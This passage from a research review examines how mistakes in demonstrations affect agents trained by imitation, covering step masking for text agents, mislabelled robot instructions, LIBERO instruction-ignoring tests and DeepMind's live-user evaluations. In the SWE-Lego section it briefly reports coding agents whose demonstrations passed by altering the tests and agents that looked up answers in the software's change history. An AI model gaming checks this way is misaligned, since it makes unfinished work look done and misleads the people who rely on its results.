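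All these robot datasets contain whatever flaws their operators happened to produce. The results suggest that selecting demonstrations sometimes helps, but they don't show how performance changes with the error rate. Measuring that would require training the same model on data with several known error rates.

### Wrong steps in the training of text agents

Text agents make it easier to control exposure to errors. A text agent is a language model that issues written commands, to a search engine or a simulated house for example, and reads the replies. Its demonstrations usually come from another language model, and a program or a stronger model can mark each wrong step. Researchers can then remove the wrong steps, train on them like any others, or leave them visible but exclude them from the loss. Excluding them is called masking. The cloning loss becomes

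$$\mathcal{L}_m(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_t m_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\right]$$

where $m_t$ is 0 for a wrong step and 1 for any other. The history $h_t$ still contains the earlier mistakes. The agent therefore learns what to do after a mistake without learning to make it.

In *AgentRefine*, Fu, He and colleagues (2025) compared all three treatments. They had GPT-4o invent small worlds and play out tasks in them, making at least two mistakes per task and correcting each after seeing the result. They trained Llama-3-8B on 8,000 examples and tested it on five benchmarks whose environments were not in the training data. The figures are success rates.

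| Benchmark | Wrong steps masked | No wrong steps in the data | Wrong steps learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores in text) | 48.5% | 49.3% | 29.9% |
| BabyAI (tasks in a grid of rooms) | 37.1% | 30.4% | 23.2% |
| SciWorld (simulated science experiments) | 7.7% | 5.5% | 3.3% |
| PDDL (planning problems) | 21.7% | 11.7% | 8.3% |
| Jericho (text adventure games) | 5.0% | 0.0% | 5.0% |

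Training on the wrong steps reduced average success across the five benchmarks to 13.9 per cent, compared with 24.0 per cent when those steps were masked. The paper's text gives the fall on SciWorld as nearly 75 per cent, but the figures in its table give 57 per cent. The agent's input contained the same mistakes in both cases, so the drop came from using them as training targets.

Removing the mistakes and their corrections gave an average of 19.4 per cent, so on most benchmarks the agent did better if it had seen mistakes and learned how to correct them. The error-free version used a newly generated dataset, which may have differed in other ways. A further test kept the same dataset but masked the corrections, and success on ALFWorld fell from 48.5 to 40.3 per cent. Fu and colleagues also found that agents from earlier projects often kept repeating a mistake in an unfamiliar environment,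 even when the environment reported an error. E.T.'s loops look similar, although they produce no error messages.

Another experiment found a much smaller effect. In *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama 2 agent on half of a set of correct demonstrations. A larger model then monitored the agent's attempts, identified its mistakes and supplied corrections. The team combined the resulting 708 corrected demonstrations with the original half to train the agent afresh.

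The average reward over five test sets, on a scale where 1 is complete success, was 0.672 with the wrong steps masked, 0.665 with them learned, and 0.624 without the 708 demonstrations. Masking made a larger difference on some test sets. It raised the reward from 0.576 to 0.660 on new SciWorld tasks, but lowered it from 0.816 to 0.716, or by about 14 of 140 chores, on ALFWorld tasks similar to those in training. Chen and colleagues suggest that ALFWorld tolerates wrong actions, so an agent that has learned some of them may benefit from exploring more widely.

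Every training example in *AgentRefine* contained at least two mistakes, compared with only about one in five in the later experiment. The two experiments also used different models, and Chen and colleagues tested in the same environments they had used for training. Having fewer mistakes in the training data is a plausible reason for the smaller effect, but these other differences could also explain it. If ALFWorld's tolerance of mistakes explains its odd result, TEACh may be similarly tolerant, since a misplaced mug there usually adds a few extra actions.

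Masking has since helped agents that repair software. *SWE-Lego* (2026) scans the programming environment's replies for error messages and masks the steps that caused them. Without masking, the share of software problems solved fell from 42.2 to 40.2 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter model, and from 52.6 to 50.4 per cent for a 32-billion-parameter one. The method leaves errors from running tests or reproducing a bug unmasked, because programmers produce those on purpose to find out what is wrong, much as a Follower might turn round to find a mug.

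Other developers mask more cautiously or more broadly. *Iris* (2026), a web-search agent, masks at most 10 per cent of the agent's turns in any one demonstration and discards demonstrations that contain repetition loops. *Agentic-R1* (2025) masks failed code and the reasoning that precedes a switch from a wrong approach to a correct one.

### Judging the outcome or the behaviour

Masking applies to single steps. The TEACh team also used a simpler filter that keeps or drops whole demonstrations based on whether the task succeeded. This filter does not remove bad habits that are common across successful demonstrations.

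*SWE-Lego* tested two changes to a filter that kept only successful demonstrations. Removing about 500 low-quality successful demonstrations, such as those that passed by altering the tests, raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 40.4 to 41.0 per cent. Adding about 4,000 failed demonstrations that had at least found the right file raised it to 42.2 per cent. The second change also made the dataset 28 per cent larger, which may explain part of the gain, but many of the failed demonstrations evidently contained steps worth copying.

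*ClawTrack* (2026) argues that a filter based on outcomes can't distinguish sound reasoning from luck, and it requires both a correct result and a good score for the steps. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) compared the two criteria directly, for agents whose task is to train other language models. An agent trained on demonstrations selected by behaviour scored 30.66 overall, compared with 26.13 for one trained on demonstrations selected by outcome. The outcome filter led to improvements in eight of the twelve test settings, and the behaviour filter in seven. But the agent trained with the outcome filter was less reliable, completing no successful training run in two of the settings, while the other agent completed at least one in all twelve.

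*Learning to Reason and Use Tools through Unsupervised Fine-Tuning* (Ferro and Lopez de Lacalle, 2026) applies an outcome filter to shopping conversations. A 70-billion-parameter model answered customers by looking up products in a simulated shop, and a second model graded its final answers. The researchers kept only the demonstrations with a perfect grade and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on them. The small model's accuracy rose from 31 to 65 per cent on questions about clothing and from 42 to 75 per cent on furniture. The larger model had scored 60 and 80 per cent, so the small model roughly matched it, given that each category had 100 test questions. Because the grades were based on the factual accuracy of the final answer, a demonstration with a wasteful search could still enter the training data if its answer was correct.

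### Scattered and repeated errors

The overall error rate in a dataset is a poor predictor of how much harm the errors will do. An agent can still learn the correct action when mistakes are scattered, but not when most demonstrators make the same mistake in the same situation. For example, two datasets of 1,000 recorded steps might each contain 50 wrong steps, an error rate of 5 per cent. In the first, the errors are spread evenly, so the correct action remains the most common one in every situation. In the second, all 50 errors occur in a situation that arises only 60 times, so the wrong action is the most common one there, and an agent that takes the likeliest action will make the mistake every time.

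Demonstrations from a single language model are especially prone to repeated errors. The model that supplied *SWE-Lego*'s demonstrations frequently misused a file-editing tool, such as by giving text where the tool expected line numbers. More demonstrations from the same model would have repeated the error. The developers corrected these calls automatically as the model worked, which cut the average demonstration from 66.6 to 62.5 turns. They also removed the record of later changes to the software after finding that agents could look up the answer there. A filter that checks only whether the repair works would have accepted demonstrations in which the agent looked up the answer.

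*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its rules for selecting demonstrations. It keeps failed attempts that rule out an approach or reveal a cause, and rejects demonstrations in which the agent repeats ineffective actions or holds on to a wrong assumption throughout. The paper's description of these rules doesn't report how much each one contributes.

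Human recordings contain both scattered and repeated errors. A wrong turn in CVDN depends on the house and the person, so training on other people's walks may correct it. Unnecessary use of the coffee machine's switch was so common among the TEACh Followers that it is more like the misused editing tool. None of the experiments described here compared the two kinds of error at the same overall rate, so the difference in their effect on a trained agent remains unmeasured.

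### The same dose for both designs

These experiments also don't settle how end-to-end and modular agents compare, because none of them trained both designs on data with the same series of error rates. Both CVDN networks and all three robot models that Yan and colleagues trained are end-to-end. The results do show that learners of the same design can react differently to the same change in data. Planner endpoints were the worst choice for one CVDN network and the second best for the other, and one filter helped SmolVLA but hurt X-VLA.

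TEACh would be a good place to run the missing experiment. Researchers could cut most of the no-ops from the recordings without disturbing what follows, then train E.T. and Symbiote on the original data, the cleaned data and a version with extra no-ops. If E.T. puts objects down and picks them up again because people did so in the demonstrations, it should do this less often when trained on the cleaned data and more often when trained on the version with extra no-ops. If the loops come mainly from failures of vision or a tendency to repeat recent actions, cleaning the data should have much less effect. Symbiote seldom produces no-ops even now, so the version with extra no-ops would be the more informative test of whether its subgoals keep it from copying them.

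## Experiments that mismatch instructions and actions

Removing the no-ops from TEACh would leave its misaligned demonstrations in place. Experiments on mismatched words and actions either pair actions with the wrong words in the training data, or train the robot on correct labels so that it encounters unexpected words only in testing. In the second kind, wrong labels can't explain the robot's failures. Nearly all of these experiments give the robot a single command. The only exception is *REI-Bench* (Jiang, Zhou and Yang, 2025), which puts the request inside a conversation.

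### How wrong labels weaken the words

Suppose the training data contain 100 recordings from one kitchen, 90 of people making coffee and 10 of people washing a plate. If every label is correct, a network that uses the labels can always predict which task follows. If 30 per cent of the labels in each group instead name the other task, the label "wash the plate" appears on 27 coffee recordings and only 7 plate recordings. The network with the lowest loss would then make coffee 79 per cent of the time when asked to wash the plate. If it always took the most likely action, it would make coffee in response to either instruction.

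Let $p$ be the share of recordings that show the commoner task and $e$ the share of wrong labels. Then

$$P(\text{commoner task} \mid \text{rarer task requested}) = \frac{pe}{pe + (1-p)(1-e)}$$

which exceeds one half whenever $e > 1 - p$. In this kitchen, any share of wrong labels between 10 and 90 per cent makes coffee the likeliest action for both requests. If the two tasks were equally common, the likeliest action would match the request as long as fewer than half the labels were wrong.

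Correct labels can also fail to teach a network to use language. *CAST* measures how much a label $\ell$ says about the action $a$ once the robot has the image $o$:

$$I(a;\ell \mid o) = H(a \mid o) - H(a \mid \ell, o)$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the action given only the image, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once the label is also known. For the choice between coffee and the plate, correct labels carry about 0.47 bits of information and the faulty ones about 0.04. If all 100 recordings showed people making coffee, even perfect labels would carry none, and a network that ignored them would have the same loss as one that used them. *CAST* calls the result posterior collapse, meaning that the policy infers the task from the image and ignores the words.

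### Training on more labels or better ones

*Robotic Skill Acquisition via Instruction Augmentation with Vision-Language Models* (Xiao, Chan and colleagues, 2022) tested how far extra labels help when many are wrong. The team had 80,000 recordings of people remotely controlling a kitchen robot in response to 551 fixed commands, and crowd workers wrote their own descriptions of 2,800 of them. The team used these descriptions to fine-tune CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, then used it to select additional instructions for the recordings from 18,719 candidates. Accepting more of CLIP's suggestions produced larger but generally less accurate datasets. The team added each dataset in turn to the original data, trained a policy by behaviour cloning and tested it on instructions that weren't in the training data.

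| Relabelled recordings added | Accurate labels | Success on new instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 42.5% |
| 17,013 | 76.0% | 56.3% |
| 38,516 | 68.8% | 60.0% |
| 80,000 | 68.0% | 50.0% |
| 240,000 | 65.3% | 48.8% |
| 128,422 | 61.9% | 40.0% |
| 800,000 | 57.0% | 35.0% |

Adding labels still helped when nearly a third of them were wrong, but adding the largest and least accurate dataset gave worse results than adding nothing. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of label accuracy, because the 800,000 new examples also greatly outnumbered the original ones. The sets of 38,516 and 80,000 examples gave different results despite having almost the same accuracy. Dataset size may explain this difference, but so may chance, since the gap is about eight successes in 80 trials.

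More varied wording did not help by itself. Replacing words in the existing instructions with synonyms lowered success from 42.5 to 27.5 per cent, and using instructions that GPT-3 proposed without seeing the images lowered it to 30.0 per cent. Synonyms usually preserve an instruction's meaning, so wrong labels may not fully explain the drop with synonyms.

Xiao and colleagues attached new instructions to unchanged actions. *CAST* also adds new actions, so the training data pairs one view of a room with several instructions and a different movement for each. If a robot originally turned right towards a hallway, a vision-language model might propose that it go left towards a door. A simpler policy that follows short commands such as "turn left" then generates the movement. In the kitchen example, this would increase the share of plate-washing, so more wrong labels would be needed to make the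 request irrelevant.

*CAST* compared two navigation policies that differed only in whether their training data included the added examples, testing them on 27 instructions in offices, a kitchen and a park. The added examples raised success by 27 percentage points, roughly doubling it. The policy without them mostly drove around in a generic way. It could follow "move between the rows of chairs", where avoiding collisions was enough, but it had trouble driving up to a named object. In a separate test with a robot arm, the added examples also doubled success when there were distracting objects on the table. Without distractors, the two policies did about equally well, because the image alone was enough to tell what to do.

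Human judges accepted only 60 to 70 per cent of *CAST*'s labels, but the policies' improvement doesn't show that wrong labels are harmless. Most of the errors concerned how the movement related to the surroundings. For example, a robot that left a path might be labelled as staying on it, and such a label can still give the right direction. The improved policies also had more training examples, and a comparison with the same number of ordinary examples would show how much the extra data contributed.

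### High scores without instructions

Most current tests of whether robots follow instructions use LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Its training demonstrations match their instructions, so the mismatch occurs only at test time. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, point out that LIBERO's test tasks repeat the training instructions, scenes and goals, with only slight changes to the objects' starting positions. A model can therefore score highly by remembering what people did in each scene.

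Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, tested three vision-language-action models on LIBERO's four groups of tasks with the instructions removed:

| Model | All groups, with instructions | Spatial, without | Object, without | Goal, without | Long, without | All groups, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 83.2% | 98.2% | 10.0% | 85.0% | 69.1% |
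| $\pi_0$ | 94.2% | 28.0% | 26.8% | 3.4% | 15.6% | 18.5% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 96.9% | 68.2% | 56.6% | 10.2% | 71.6% | 51.7% |

The differences between groups depend on how much each scene reveals about the task. A robot that can perform every task perfectly but receives no instruction does best by choosing the commonest task for each scene. Its success rate is then

$$S = \sum_o P(o)\,\max_{\ell} P(\ell \mid o)$$

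where $P(o)$ is how often a scene occurs and $P(\ell \mid o)$ is how often each task occurs in it. With only one task per scene, $S$ is 100 per cent. With ten equally common tasks in one scene, it is 10 per cent. The Goal tasks share a scene, and there OpenVLA-OFT and $\pi_{0.5}$ scored about 10 per cent.

*Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found a similar pattern after replacing every instruction with a generic command such as "do something". A version of $\pi_0$ with an added steering method still averaged 62.5 per cent, but scored only 5.4 per cent on the Goal tasks. *LangForce* (2026) instead measured how well models could predict the instruction from the images. On 40,000 samples from the Goal tasks, a baseline model predicted the instructions better than LangForce did. The paper interprets this as overconfidence in what the image shows. Better prediction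 could also mean that the images contained real clues, for example if some showed the arm already reaching for an object.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, also tested OpenVLA-OFT with blank instructions and found little change on the Object tasks. They report a significant fall only on the Long tasks, whereas Fang and colleagues found by far the largest fall on the Goal tasks. Different versions of the model might explain the disagreement.

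Fei and colleagues concluded that models tend to ignore instructions completely, which is too strong for most of the models they tested. When the team made the instructions longer and more conversational, or described objects indirectly, success fell by 14.0 to 49.7 percentage points across ten models, averaging 25.3. Models that ignored their instructions would not have been affected by these changes. The large drop for $\pi_0$ without instructions is also evidence that it uses them. However, sensitivity to wording does not establish understanding, since unfamiliar words may disrupt a model that never linked the original ones to the right object.

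Zhou and colleagues give a more extreme example. A robot trained to put salad dressing in a basket made almost the same movements when its instruction was replaced with "xxx" or a random string of letters. This is an illustration, not a measured success rate, and the scene had only one trained task, which is where one would most expect this behaviour.

### Requests for a different task

Asking for a different but possible task in the same scene is a better test than giving a blank or nonsensical instruction, which leaves the robot no correct alternative to the task it learned. When Fei and colleagues replaced "pick up the alphabet soup" with "pick up the tomato sauce" and made similar changes to other instructions, success fell almost to zero. The robots tended to go for the original object.

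Fang and colleagues built a larger test of this kind, LIBERO-CF, with 50 new tasks in familiar scenes. They counted how often each model completed the requested task and how often it completed the original one instead.

| Model | Completed the requested task | Completed the original task |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| $\pi_0$ | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 13.2% | 60.9% |

The right-hand column shows that the robots often did something else successfully, so a lack of skill alone doesn't explain their low scores on new tasks. When Fang and colleagues removed the original target object from one group of scenes but kept the new instructions, average success rose from 20.0 to 40.0 per cent. The robots had therefore been failing some tasks they could sometimes do because the familiar object was present. Lack of skill probably explains some of the remaining failures.

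Zhou and colleagues tested a combined request, which is closer to a household chore. Their robot could put a bowl on a stove and could turn the stove on, but it consistently failed when told to do both in one instruction. The robot may have understood the request but been unable to join the two movements, so the failure doesn't necessarily show that it ignored the words.

The models also differ in how they fail. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded where six models first closed the gripper. When the team kept the scene the same but requested a different object in it, OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA went to the location of the scene's original task. $\pi_0$, $\pi_0$-FAST and, in most trials, $\pi_{0.5}$ responded to the new words, but went to where the requested object had been during training instead of where it was now. For these three models, the instruction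 mainly retrieves a memorised location.

In Fang and colleagues' test, $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$ more often went back to the original task. Many of the requests named objects that had only been in the background during training, or had not appeared at all, so the models may have had no memorised location for them.

Zhang and colleagues examined why $\pi_{0.5}$ usually failed to reach objects that they had moved. In this model, the instruction can influence the movement directly or through the parts that process the image. By a strict count, the unmodified model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 trials. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, while blocking the direct route raised it to 64. In the original scenes, the model still reached the object in 199 of 200 trials with the direct route blocked. Both routes had led to the same movement throughout training, because the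 object was always where the memorised movement ended. Strengthening the image route and suppressing the direct one raised task success with moved objects from 16.6 to 40.8 per cent, without retraining. The model could therefore often locate the right object, but the memorised movement overrode this.

Robots trained on matching words and actions also carry out the wrong task, so E.T. did not necessarily learn to act against the dialogue from misaligned Followers. An agent can probably infer less about its task from a room in TEACh than from a scene in LIBERO, because many of TEACh's twelve chores can be done in a kitchen. But it can also use the past actions in the EDH history. If these include washing a mug and putting it under the coffee machine, the agent can guess the rest of the chore without reading the conversation.

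### A request inside a conversation

Modular agents can also misread what a person wants. Jiang and colleagues tested planners that use a language model to turn a request into steps for a simulated household robot. They started with ALFRED tasks that one planner, LLaMA3.1-8B with the SayCan method, had completed from clear instructions. GPT-4o-mini then rewrote each instruction more conversationally and added several earlier turns of dialogue. Those turns mentioned relevant objects and other things in the room, and the prompt marked them as not requiring action.

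LLaMA3.1-8B with SayCan succeeded on 57.7 per cent of tasks when it received only the rewritten request, and on 46.9 per cent when it also received the earlier dialogue, even though the request still named every object. The planner had already completed every underlying task once, so even 57.7 per cent is a drop from 100 per cent. Some of that drop may come from the new wording, and some from tasks the planner had completed by luck when the team selected them.

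Jiang and colleagues also replaced object names with vaguer expressions, such as "the heated one" for a potato. They made only the final request vague in one version, and in another they also made the dialogue vague, except for the first mention of each object. The table gives the same planner's success rates, including those with a method that rewrites the request before planning.

| How the person refers to objects | Request alone | With earlier dialogue | With dialogue, request rewritten first |
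|---|---|---|---|
| By name | 57.7% | 46.9% | 59.0% |
| Vaguely in the request only | 13.1% | 30.1% | 33.6% |
| Vaguely almost throughout | 9.4% | 22.1% | 29.3% |

The dialogue distracted the planner when the request was clear but helped it when the request was vague, so discarding the dialogue would make vague requests harder to handle. As the references became vaguer, the planner missed the right object in 53.9 per cent of tasks, up from 22.6 per cent. Failures in which it identified the object but planned badly fell from 30.5 to 24.0 per cent. GPT-4o-mini with SayCan had similar difficulties, and its performance fell from 45.0 per cent with the clearest dialogues to 24.3 per cent with the vaguest.

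These failures don't come from copying household demonstrations, because the planners rely on prompting general language models. The test is easier than TEACh in some respects, because its dialogues are synthetic and lead up to one final request. In TEACh, the Commanders' and Followers' messages crossed, and they sometimes changed their plans partway through.

Rewriting the request first lets the model identify what the person means before it produces a plan, much as FILM extracts a task type and its arguments before applying its rules. For clear requests, this restored all the performance the planner had lost when Jiang and colleagues added the dialogue. It helped less with vague requests, and it lowered the success of DeepSeekMath-7B, a model trained for mathematics that followed instructions poorly.

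## Tests with live users and physical robots

Most of the tests described so far use a conversation that was fixed before the agent acts. A live user can watch the agent pick up the wrong mug, tell it so, and decide at the end whether the result is what they wanted. Between 2020 and 2022, DeepMind had live users test agents trained by behaviour cloning. The agents are old and small, but the papers describe in unusual detail how people judged them.

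### Demonstrations from a simulated playroom

In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues at DeepMind paired people as "setter" and "solver" in a simulated room of toys and furniture. The setter received a general prompt, such as to ask the other player to lift something, then looked around the room and typed a specific instruction or question. The solver responded. The team collected 610,608 episodes, about two years of play.

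Solvers took 28 seconds on average to respond to a request, so they had less opportunity to drift off task than a TEACh Follower making breakfast. But only the setter knew what they meant by a request. In one episode the setter looked at a red toy aeroplane and asked for "the object next to the magenta table". The solver lifted a blue keyboard that was also next to the table, and the episode counted as a success.

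The team wrote that the data included clumsiness, misspellings and lapses of attention, and that imitation learning can't by itself distinguish human skill from human error. They didn't count how many demonstrations were faulty.

### How often the clones succeeded

Raters watched recordings of each agent as the solver and marked each episode as a success or a failure. They judged recordings of human pairs the same way.

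| Solver | Judged successful |
|---|---|
| Human | over 90% |
| Behaviour cloning alone | 20.1% |
| Cloning with two extra prediction tasks | 37.3% |
| The same, with a reward for human-like behaviour | 46.8% |
| The same, also practising on replayed human instructions | 57.0% |

The two extra prediction tasks were to judge whether an image and an instruction came from the same episode and to identify the coloured objects in view. The team trained a second network, the discriminator, to estimate the probability $D$ that a short stretch of images and language came from a human episode. The agent's reward was $-\ln(1-D)$, which is about 0.1 when $D$ is 0.1 and 2.3 when $D$ is 0.9.

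On this measure, incorrect demonstrations can explain only a small part of the clone's failures. With cloning alone, the clone fell about 80 points short of perfect success, while the people it copied fell less than 10 points short, leaving a gap of 70 points or more between them. Both the people and the clone could still have made many wasted movements, because these don't count against success.

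The discriminator's reward also does not distinguish good human behaviour from bad. An ideally trained agent would encounter the same situations as the demonstrators, with the same frequency, including those caused by their mistakes. The rise from 37.3 to 46.8 per cent is therefore best interpreted as closer imitation of the demonstrators.

A smaller experiment supports this reading. The team trained agents to put a named object on a bed, using 40,498 human episodes selected because the person succeeded. Although every demonstration was successful, the agent trained by cloning alone seemed to pick up objects at random and put them on the bed. It had learned what people do in that room but not which object the words referred to. Adding the extra prediction tasks improved the result considerably.

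Predicting people's actions more accurately did not reliably make an agent better either. The two agents trained with the discriminator predicted held-out human actions less well than the clones, yet raters judged them successful more often. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022), from the same group, found that prediction accuracy and success with live users had a rank correlation of only 0.46 across many agents. One reason is that the cloning loss gives a moment of doing nothing as much weight as the one grasp the task depends on.

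### What changes with a live user

The 2020 team also had people give instructions to four of the agents directly, in 27,895 episodes. The best agent succeeded in 59.0 per cent, close to its 57.0 per cent on replayed instructions. Separate raters judged these live episodes from recordings, so the result doesn't measure the users' own satisfaction.

In the next study, *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), the person giving the instructions judged the agent. The new agent, MIA, had 57 million parameters and learned from nearly three years of play in a house with several rooms. Its training combined behaviour cloning with matching images to instructions. MIA succeeded in just over 70 per cent of live interactions, which was 75 per cent of the success rate of people in the same role. The paper's abstract instead gives 75 per cent as MIA's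 own success rate. The house, the data and the judges had all changed since 2020, so the improvement over the earlier 59.0 per cent can't be credited to the agent alone.

The team found that MIA couldn't "clear" a table or shelf because its training episodes didn't contain that command. After further training that included about an hour of people doing the task, MIA performed it almost perfectly. This failure came from missing demonstrations, and the paper has no corresponding test in which the team removed incorrect ones.

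Live scores also depend on how people treat the agent. MIA's users did not try to make it fail. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* reports that people gradually give easier instructions to less capable agents, which raises their scores and makes the differences between agents look smaller than they are.

To control for this, the group built a test from recorded situations. The agent is first forced to repeat a person's actions from part of a recorded episode, and then chooses its own. The test resembles TEACh's EDH test, but human annotators judge whether the agent did what the setter asked, so the agent isn't penalised for leaving out the person's irrelevant changes. Scores on this test had a rank correlation of 0.81 with live success. However, the setter does nothing after the agent takes over, so the test can't measure how an agent responds to a correction.

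The average person scored only about 73 per cent on this test, though experts could reach nearly 100 per cent. The group reviewed 100 human attempts that annotators had marked as failures:

| Reason for the failure mark | Attempts |
|---|---|
| The player made no attempt | 25 |
| The player was imprecise or inattentive | 19 |
| The player ran out of time | 13 |
| The player couldn't control the avatar | 2 |
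| The annotator applied the criteria too strictly | 15 |
| The answer was ambiguous | 15 |
| The annotator marked a success as a failure | 11 |

Judging errors accounted for 41 of the 100 apparent failures. The other 59 show that people in this setting do produce bad episodes, but the sample contains only apparent failures, so it doesn't show how common bad episodes are in the training data. Because people sometimes fail, an agent can beat the human average here without being especially good at the task.

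### Training on human judgements

The group then changed what the agent was trained to do. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), raters watched recorded episodes and marked the moments when the solver moved towards the goal or away from it. Their instructions were to give a negative mark for a clear mistake or for anything irrelevant to the request, which covers both incorrect actions and misaligned intent. The raters made about 5.1 million marks on 364,690 episodes, some with human solvers and some with agents.

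A reward model learned from these marks to assign a utility $U(x_{\le t})$ to everything that had happened in an episode up to time $t$. If all the marks between times $t$ and $t'$ were positive, training minimised

$$-\ln \sigma\big(U(x_{\le t'}) - U(x_{\le t})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

which pushes the later utility above the earlier one. If all the marks were negative, training pushed it below. The team also created mismatches on purpose. In some episodes they swapped the setter's instruction with one from another episode, and they taught the model to treat the result as incorrect behaviour. In behaviour cloning, the same swap would have taught the agent to carry out the wrong task.

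The agent's reward at each step was the change in utility,

$$r_t = U(x_{\le t+1}) - U(x_{\le t})$$

If putting a toy down lowers the utility by 1 and picking it up again raises it by 1, the two rewards cancel and the no-op gains nothing. Training also multiplied each successive reward by a further factor of 0.96, so the total becomes a small loss ($-1 + 0.96 = -0.04$) and any delay shrinks later rewards. The loss would be larger if the reward model had learned that raters dislike fiddling, whereas behaviour cloning does not penalise the no-op at all.

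The team trained a cloned agent further on the reward and the cloning loss together, so training still partly favoured copying people's mistakes. The agent practised in recorded rooms while the simulator replayed the human setter's actions. The replayed setter couldn't answer questions or react to mistakes, which limited what the agent could learn about conversation.

The resulting agent succeeded in 89 per cent of live interactions, as judged by the people giving the instructions. The paper gives this as 93 per cent of the human success rate in one place and 92 per cent in another. The agent succeeded significantly more often than one trained by cloning alone, and it finished sooner. If users gave easier instructions to the cloning-only agent, as they tended to do with weaker agents, the measured difference understates the true one.

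On a scripted task of placing one object next to another, cloning stopped helping after about 700,000 updates, while adding the reward roughly doubled the success rate. Both versions used the same network architecture, apart from an extra output used in training. This is good evidence that a single end-to-end network could do much better than its cloned version did, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from unlearning human mistakes. The new training also gave the agent practice at recovering from its own errors and millions of additional judgements, and the team didn't count no-ops or irrelevant actions before and after.

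The source of the reward mattered too. Agents that the team trained on programmed rewards for six scripted tasks did well on those tasks but poorly on requests that people had made up. The paper acknowledges that an agent trained on human judgements may avoid an action that raters often mark as a step backwards, even when it is the only route to the goal. For example, a rater who didn't understand the plan might mark it as a step backwards when a Minecraft Builder removes a temporary support.

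All these results come from DeepMind, which built the agents and did not release the environment, the data or the annotation tools. Outside researchers therefore couldn't rerun the tests with less cooperative users, or check the demonstrations for the mistakes the agents made.

### Public users

In Amazon's Alexa Prize SimBot Challenge, university teams built agents to control a simulated robot. Alexa customers told the robot what to do and rated the experience. The entries ranged from systems with many separate parts to Heriot-Watt University's EMMA, in which one network takes images and dialogue as input and outputs the next action as text.

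Customers are a less select group than paid players who have learned the controls, but they still choose to take part, and those who lose patience can leave before finishing the task. Their ratings cover the whole experience, including speech recognition, delays and how well the robot explained a failure. A modular entry could therefore score higher than EMMA because it gave clearer hints, or lower because it was slow. Logs of the robot's actions would be more useful than ratings for studying copied mistakes, provided someone compared them with the demonstrations each team had used.

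### Pipelines and joint models in text dialogue

Text-only systems for tasks such as booking a restaurant make it easier to compare designs, because they involve no cameras or movement. In *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?* (2020), Takanobu and colleagues built complete systems from different components and measured how often each one achieved the user's goal. Some were pipelines, with separate parts for understanding the user, tracking their goal, choosing a response and wording it. Others used joint models that combined two or more of these steps. A pipeline achieved the most user goals, and pipelines often did better than joint models.

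This agrees with the results from TEACh, but the comparison has a similar confound. Each part of a pipeline learns from detailed labels for its own step, while a joint model learns from coarser ones. The pipeline's advantage may therefore come from the more detailed labels and not from the division into parts.

The study also found that a component's score on its own doesn't reliably predict how well the whole system will do. TRADE, a model that tracks what the user wants, beat its rival SUMBT when the two were tested alone, but a complete system scored lower with TRADE (22.4 per cent) than with SUMBT (27.8 per cent). Takanobu and colleagues suggest that noisy labels in the dialogue data may be responsible, though they didn't test this by correcting the labels. A tracker can earn a high score by reproducing wrong labels, as an agent can in EDH, and then fail when a user needs the right answer.

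Similarity to human replies was also a poor guide to how useful a system was. The model HDSA produced wording closer to the recorded human responses than LaRL did, but LaRL, which had additional training by reinforcement learning, was much better at finding options that met the user's requirements. In the playroom, too, the system that copied people more closely was less useful.

The system-level scores came mainly from a simulated user. A simulated user lets researchers test many combinations under the same conditions, but it won't get bored or phrase a request in a way its programmers never considered.

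### Spoken corrections to physical robots

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, used spoken corrections with real robots in *Hi Robot* (2025). As Gao and colleagues describe it, a vision-language model turns the person's request and later feedback into a short step, which a learned low-level policy carries out. If the robot is clearing a table and the person says that an item isn't rubbish, the model can respond with a new step, such as putting the item back.

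Hi Robot compares this system with a single-level policy that received the person's words directly, on tasks including clearing tables and making sandwiches. It reports that the two-level system matched people's intentions better and completed more of the tasks. Physical Intelligence chose the tasks and the corrections and was testing its own system, so the result is weak evidence of how the robot would cope with an unfamiliar user at home. The experiment also compared two finished systems without tracing either one's errors to particular demonstrations.

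Hi Robot's two-level design has a good chance of helping with misaligned intent, because the upper level can use a large pretrained model's language ability to interpret requests such as "leave that one", which few robot demonstrations cover. But the lower level is still a network trained on recorded robot movements, so it can learn hesitations and clumsy grasps from the recordings. Hi Robot is closer to Symbiote than to FILM in what it passes between its parts, but it uses a learned policy where Symbiote uses a path planner.

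*τ₀-VLA* (2026) sets out the division formally. The upper level produces a subtask $z_t^\star$, and the lower level then generates the next $H$ actions from

$$\pi_\theta\big(a_{t:t+H-1} \mid o_t,\ s_t,\ z_t^\star\big)$$

where $o_t$ is the current camera images and $s_t$ the state of the robot's own body. The person's original words don't appear in this expression. If the upper level writes "pick up the cup" when the person asked for the bowl, the lower level has no way to notice. The upper level can spend additional computation on a difficult choice before it commits to a subtask, which should help with mistakes of that kind. It can't help if the lower level ignores its instruction and repeats a familiar movement, as several single-level models did when researchers asked for a different object in a familiar scene.

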